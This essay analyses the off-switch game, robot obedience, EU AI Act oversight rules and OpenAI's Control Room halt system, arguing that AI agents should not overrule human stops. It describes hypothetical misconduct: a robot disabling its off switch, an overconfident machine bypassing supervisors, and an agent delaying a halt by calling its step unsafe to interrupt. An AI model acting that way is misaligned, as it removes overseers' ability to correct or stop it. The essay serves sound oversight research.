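If the human judges perfectly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than acting at once or switching off. The human allows the action when its utility, U, is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting keeps every gain and avoids every loss. Acting at once also incurs the losses, and switching off gives up the gains. Waiting is strictly better whenever both a good and a bad outcome are possible, even if the robot puts the chance of a good one at 99 percent.

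Deferring to a human helps only if the human's decision carries information about U, the value of the robot's action to the human. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would yield an average of the payoffs from acting and switching off, which cannot exceed the higher of the two. The robot must also be uncertain about U, because a robot that already knows U learns nothing from the human and can only lose if the human errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge its driving.

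Designers could strengthen the incentive to wait by making the robot less certain. But in the paper's simulations, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified produced less value for the human, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### A worked example

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −60 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 6 = 3 on average, and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9. Now suppose the human lets a bad action through 20 percent of the time and stops a good one with probability q. Waiting is then worth

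0.9·(1 − q)·10 − 0.1·0.2·60 = 7.8 − 9q

This is more than 3 when q is below 0.53. The human can wrongly stop half of all good actions and still be worth consulting, because one bad action loses as much as six good ones gain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who errs more often when less is at stake. This person allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means poorer judgement. Someone who allows the −60 action 20 percent of the time has a β of about 43, and would stop the +10 action 44 percent of the time. Waiting for this person is worth 3.8, still slightly better than acting.

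In the model, switching the robot off does no harm. That is reasonable if the human decides before the robot starts, as in the game, but many real interventions come later. A car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a crash, and a data transfer that stops halfway may leave records split between the old database and the new one. If stopping a good action midway is worth −10, waiting is worth only 7.8 − 18q, and the limit on q falls to 0.27. Waiting for the person who stops 44 percent of good actions is then worth −0.2, which is less than never starting.

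In general, let p be the chance that the action is good, G its gain if good and L its loss if bad. The human misses a fraction m of bad actions, and each unneeded stop costs c on top of the lost gain. Waiting beats acting if

q < (1 − p)·(1 − m)·L / (p·(G + c))

The numerator is the average loss the human prevents, and the denominator is the average loss if the human stopped every good action. Lowering c raises the limit, so a system can defer to a less accurate supervisor when stopping it causes little loss.

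Real values of q vary widely. In Karakaya's first motorway experiment, drivers interrupted 48 of 112 correct manoeuvres, or 43 percent, which lies between the two limits. On the test track in Virginia, drivers interrupted 6 percent. These rates show that the loss from stopping could plausibly decide whether a machine should defer. They do not establish whether those cars should have deferred, because the gains and losses in the example are invented.

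### When the machine learns from orders

The robot in the off-switch game can't disobey once it has asked. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that can. In the paper's model, only the human knows how much each feature of an outcome matters. In each round, the human orders an action. The robot estimates the human's preferences from all the orders so far and takes the action that the estimate rates highest, even if the human ordered a different one.

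A robot that estimates what a human wants from their orders, and acts on that estimate, does better on average than one that always obeys, if the human sometimes errs and the robot's model of the human is correct. The orders contain random mistakes, but the robot can learn what the human wants from the pattern of orders. As its estimate improves, the robot obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human. A more error-prone human eventually gains more from such a robot, but has to wait longer because the robot learns more slowly from poor orders.

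The result can reverse when the model is wrong. For example, a delivery robot's model might include speed and energy use but not noise. At night, its owner might order it to take a slower route that uses more energy but avoids a street where people are sleeping. No weighting of speed and energy would make this route the best one, so the robot's program would treat a sensible order as a mistake. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

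Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate of the human's preferences based on that order alone would have led to the same action. If the model is adequate and the robot uses the estimation method they recommend, the actions nearly always match. If they often differ, the model probably lacks something the human cares about, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

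Their robot also illustrates a more basic objection, which *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites as the "problem of fully updated deference". In the original game, the robot has a reason to wait only while it is uncertain. Once it has learned everything it can from the human, it no longer has that reason, even if it has learned the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. A robot with another source of information about U may have an incentive to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide alone.

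In the game, the human also knows U fully, which supervisors rarely do. In Mountain View, according to Waymo, the software was tracking a motorcycle that the test driver had not seen. A supervisor can reason perfectly and still stop a good action if the machine has information they lack. Showing them that information would lower q without reducing their control.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the original assumptions about the shape of the robot's uncertainty and the pattern of human error, which it calls typically unrealistic, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The result is more general, but designers would still have to estimate how often supervisors err, and the driving experiments show how much that rate depends on the situation.

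### Laws and standards on overriding a machine

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output. The overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", so the article does not require the same controls on every system. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording, including amendments up to 27 July 2026.

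The article requires any stop to leave the system in a safe state, since stopping can be dangerous. It also requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It does not mention the opposite error of interrupting a correct action, but it does require that overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, which should make that error less frequent. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who warns that many people treat human oversight as a panacea, even though humans do not always judge AI decisions well.

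The article requires at least two competent people to confirm a match from some biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. A second check catches more bad actions but also blocks more good ones. In the worked example, if two people must both approve an action and they make mistakes independently, they let through 4 percent of bad actions. But adding the second person improves the average result only if each person blocks fewer than about 12 percent of good actions.

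SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Under its 2021 taxonomy, quoted by Karakaya, a Level 4 or 5 car whose automation cannot continue need not let a user take over, and "may be designed to disallow it in order to reduce crash risk". The taxonomy does not specify when a car should do this. It is descriptive, not law, so it neither requires nor authorises a manufacturer to block the driver. By contrast, a classification by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute lets the driver override an automatic safety stop by steering, braking, accelerating or using an on/off switch.

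The German approach helps when the car is wrong about the road, and the SAE option helps when the driver is. Blocking only some of the driver's controls may not be enough, as with the disabled pedals in Karakaya's simulator.

### Why an AI agent should not overrule a stop

The strongest argument for making the human's stop absolute is that the machine's estimate of its own correctness may be wrong. In the worked example, a machine that puts the chance of a bad action at 10 percent would not wait for a human who stops 60 percent of good actions, because it calculates that acting is worth 3 and waiting 2.4. If the true chance of a bad action is 30 percent, acting is worth −11 and waiting −0.8. The machine would then bypass the human when even this poor supervisor would prevent most of the loss.

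A programming error, missing information or a badly specified goal could give a machine a wrong estimate. Calculating more carefully wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the numbers the machine starts with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent that is too confident in its estimates will be hard to correct.

Outside evidence about AI models is not yet strong enough to remove this concern. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluation group METR assesses Anthropic's case on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's criticism is mild: it thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could use more analysis in some places. OpenAI is more critical of its own methods in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, of the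 kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls such cases an aspiration for AI training and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in those industries, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

Letting a car block a driver's takeover is easier to justify than letting an AI agent overrule a stop command. The car has to detect whether a vehicle occupies the next lane, and engineers can test how often its sensors get that wrong. The agent would have to judge whether its action was what the user really wanted, which is much harder to test. Obeying the driver could also kill someone within seconds, while most agents can halt without physical danger.

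The toddler example does not justify overruling stops either. The designer can give the switch to a parent instead of the child, or require a key to use the manual controls, so that the car does not have to evaluate each press of the switch. Designers can also use the formula to decide which actions an agent should submit for approval, without letting the agent ignore a stop once it has begun acting.

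### Limits on what an intervention can do

The best argument for restricting interventions is that supervisors predictably make some of them badly and can do much more than stop the machine. In the off-switch game, the human can only allow or prevent an action, but a driver can also steer into an occupied lane, and an engineer can reinstall faulty code. Supervisors can therefore be allowed to stop the machine at any time without also being allowed to take other actions immediately.

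A delay is the simplest restriction, but it is risky if the machine keeps working in the meantime. Suppose half of all interventions are needed, and each second of a bad action does damage that takes one minute to repair. A five-second delay then adds an average of 2.5 minutes of repair work per intervention. If the delay leads people to withdraw one in five of their unneeded interventions, and each would have wasted 20 minutes, it saves an average of only 2 minutes per intervention. But if the machine pauses during those five seconds, the damage stops and the delay does almost no harm.

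It is therefore better to let the pause take effect immediately and slow down only the steps that follow. A supervisor could pause an agent with one click but would have to confirm before deleting its work or restoring an old backup. The confirmation could list the files that would change. This keeps the supervisor in control while giving them more time and information before the most harmful responses.

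Limits on the size of a correction work in a similar way. When a user undoes an agent's last change, the system could restore one file by default and restore the whole project only if the user explicitly chooses that. The larger option has to remain available because restoring files one by one is too slow if an agent has corrupted hundreds of them.

### Making a stop cheap

A safe stop is the most general way to limit the harm from an intervention. In SAE's taxonomy, a car that cannot continue should reach a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. It may stop in its own lane or on the hard shoulder, and under the German classification it should choose whichever is less risky in the current traffic. Engineers have to work out these options before the journey, because there is no time to do so in an emergency.

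Software can have safe stops too. Consider an agent that moves 1,000 customer records to a new database. If it copies and deletes the records one at a time, a stop after 600 leaves them split between two places. A safer procedure has four steps:

1. Copy all the records and leave the originals unchanged.
2. Check that the copy is complete.
3. Switch the company's systems to the new database.
4. Delete the originals after a waiting period.

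Stopping during the first two steps does little harm, since the old database is still complete and in use. The switch should be a single operation that either happens fully or not at all. After the switch, the user can still go back to the old database because the originals remain, although someone would have to carry over any changes customers had made since. Only the deletion can't be reversed, and by then the user has had time to find mistakes.

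If an agent decides when it has reached a safe stopping point, it could keep running on the grounds that its current step is unsafe to interrupt. The designer should therefore define the safe points in advance and set a time limit for reaching one, after which the agent halts wherever it is. The user should also be able to halt the agent immediately and accept a half-finished step, for example when the agent is sending private data to a stranger.

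A mistaken stop does even less harm if the human pauses the action before deciding whether to cancel it. In the worked example, suppose a pause lowers the value by 1 and the human, after looking more closely, always lets a good action resume. Waiting is then worth 7.8 − 0.9q. Even if the human paused every good action, waiting would still be worth 6.9, more than twice the value of acting at once. This assumes that the second look is accurate and that nothing important happens during the pause, but a concert may sell out while an agent's ticket purchase is on hold.

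OpenAI uses this approach for models that work on long tasks. A monitoring system checks everything the model has done in a session, not just its latest action, for signs that it is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session without waiting for the user to notice a problem. It then alerts the user, who makes the final decision and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

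### OpenAI's central halt system

A stop message works only if the agent follows it, and agents sometimes continue with an old instruction. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system that works from outside the model. According to OpenAI, the system tracks all the jobs in which models produce output on its research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

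凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, raise an alarm or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every time. OpenAI aims to make it immediate.

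Thirty-five seconds is fast for a human organisation, but an agent that issued a command every two seconds could issue 17 more before the halt. Cutting off the model's output also may not end a program the agent has already started, or retrieve data it has sent. The system therefore works best with isolated test environments, where the model cannot reach the outside world and so can do less harm before it is halted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists such environments among the company's safeguards during research.

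Control Room also stops models if it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. The software then refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and that the company is extending it to others. A fault could therefore interrupt a great deal of legitimate research, but it would mainly waste time and computing power, so stopping the models is a sensible default.

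A moving car cannot cut off its automation in the same way, because nothing would then be steering it. SAE's taxonomy allows for a separate vehicle function, outside the automated driving system, that stops the car if that system fails.
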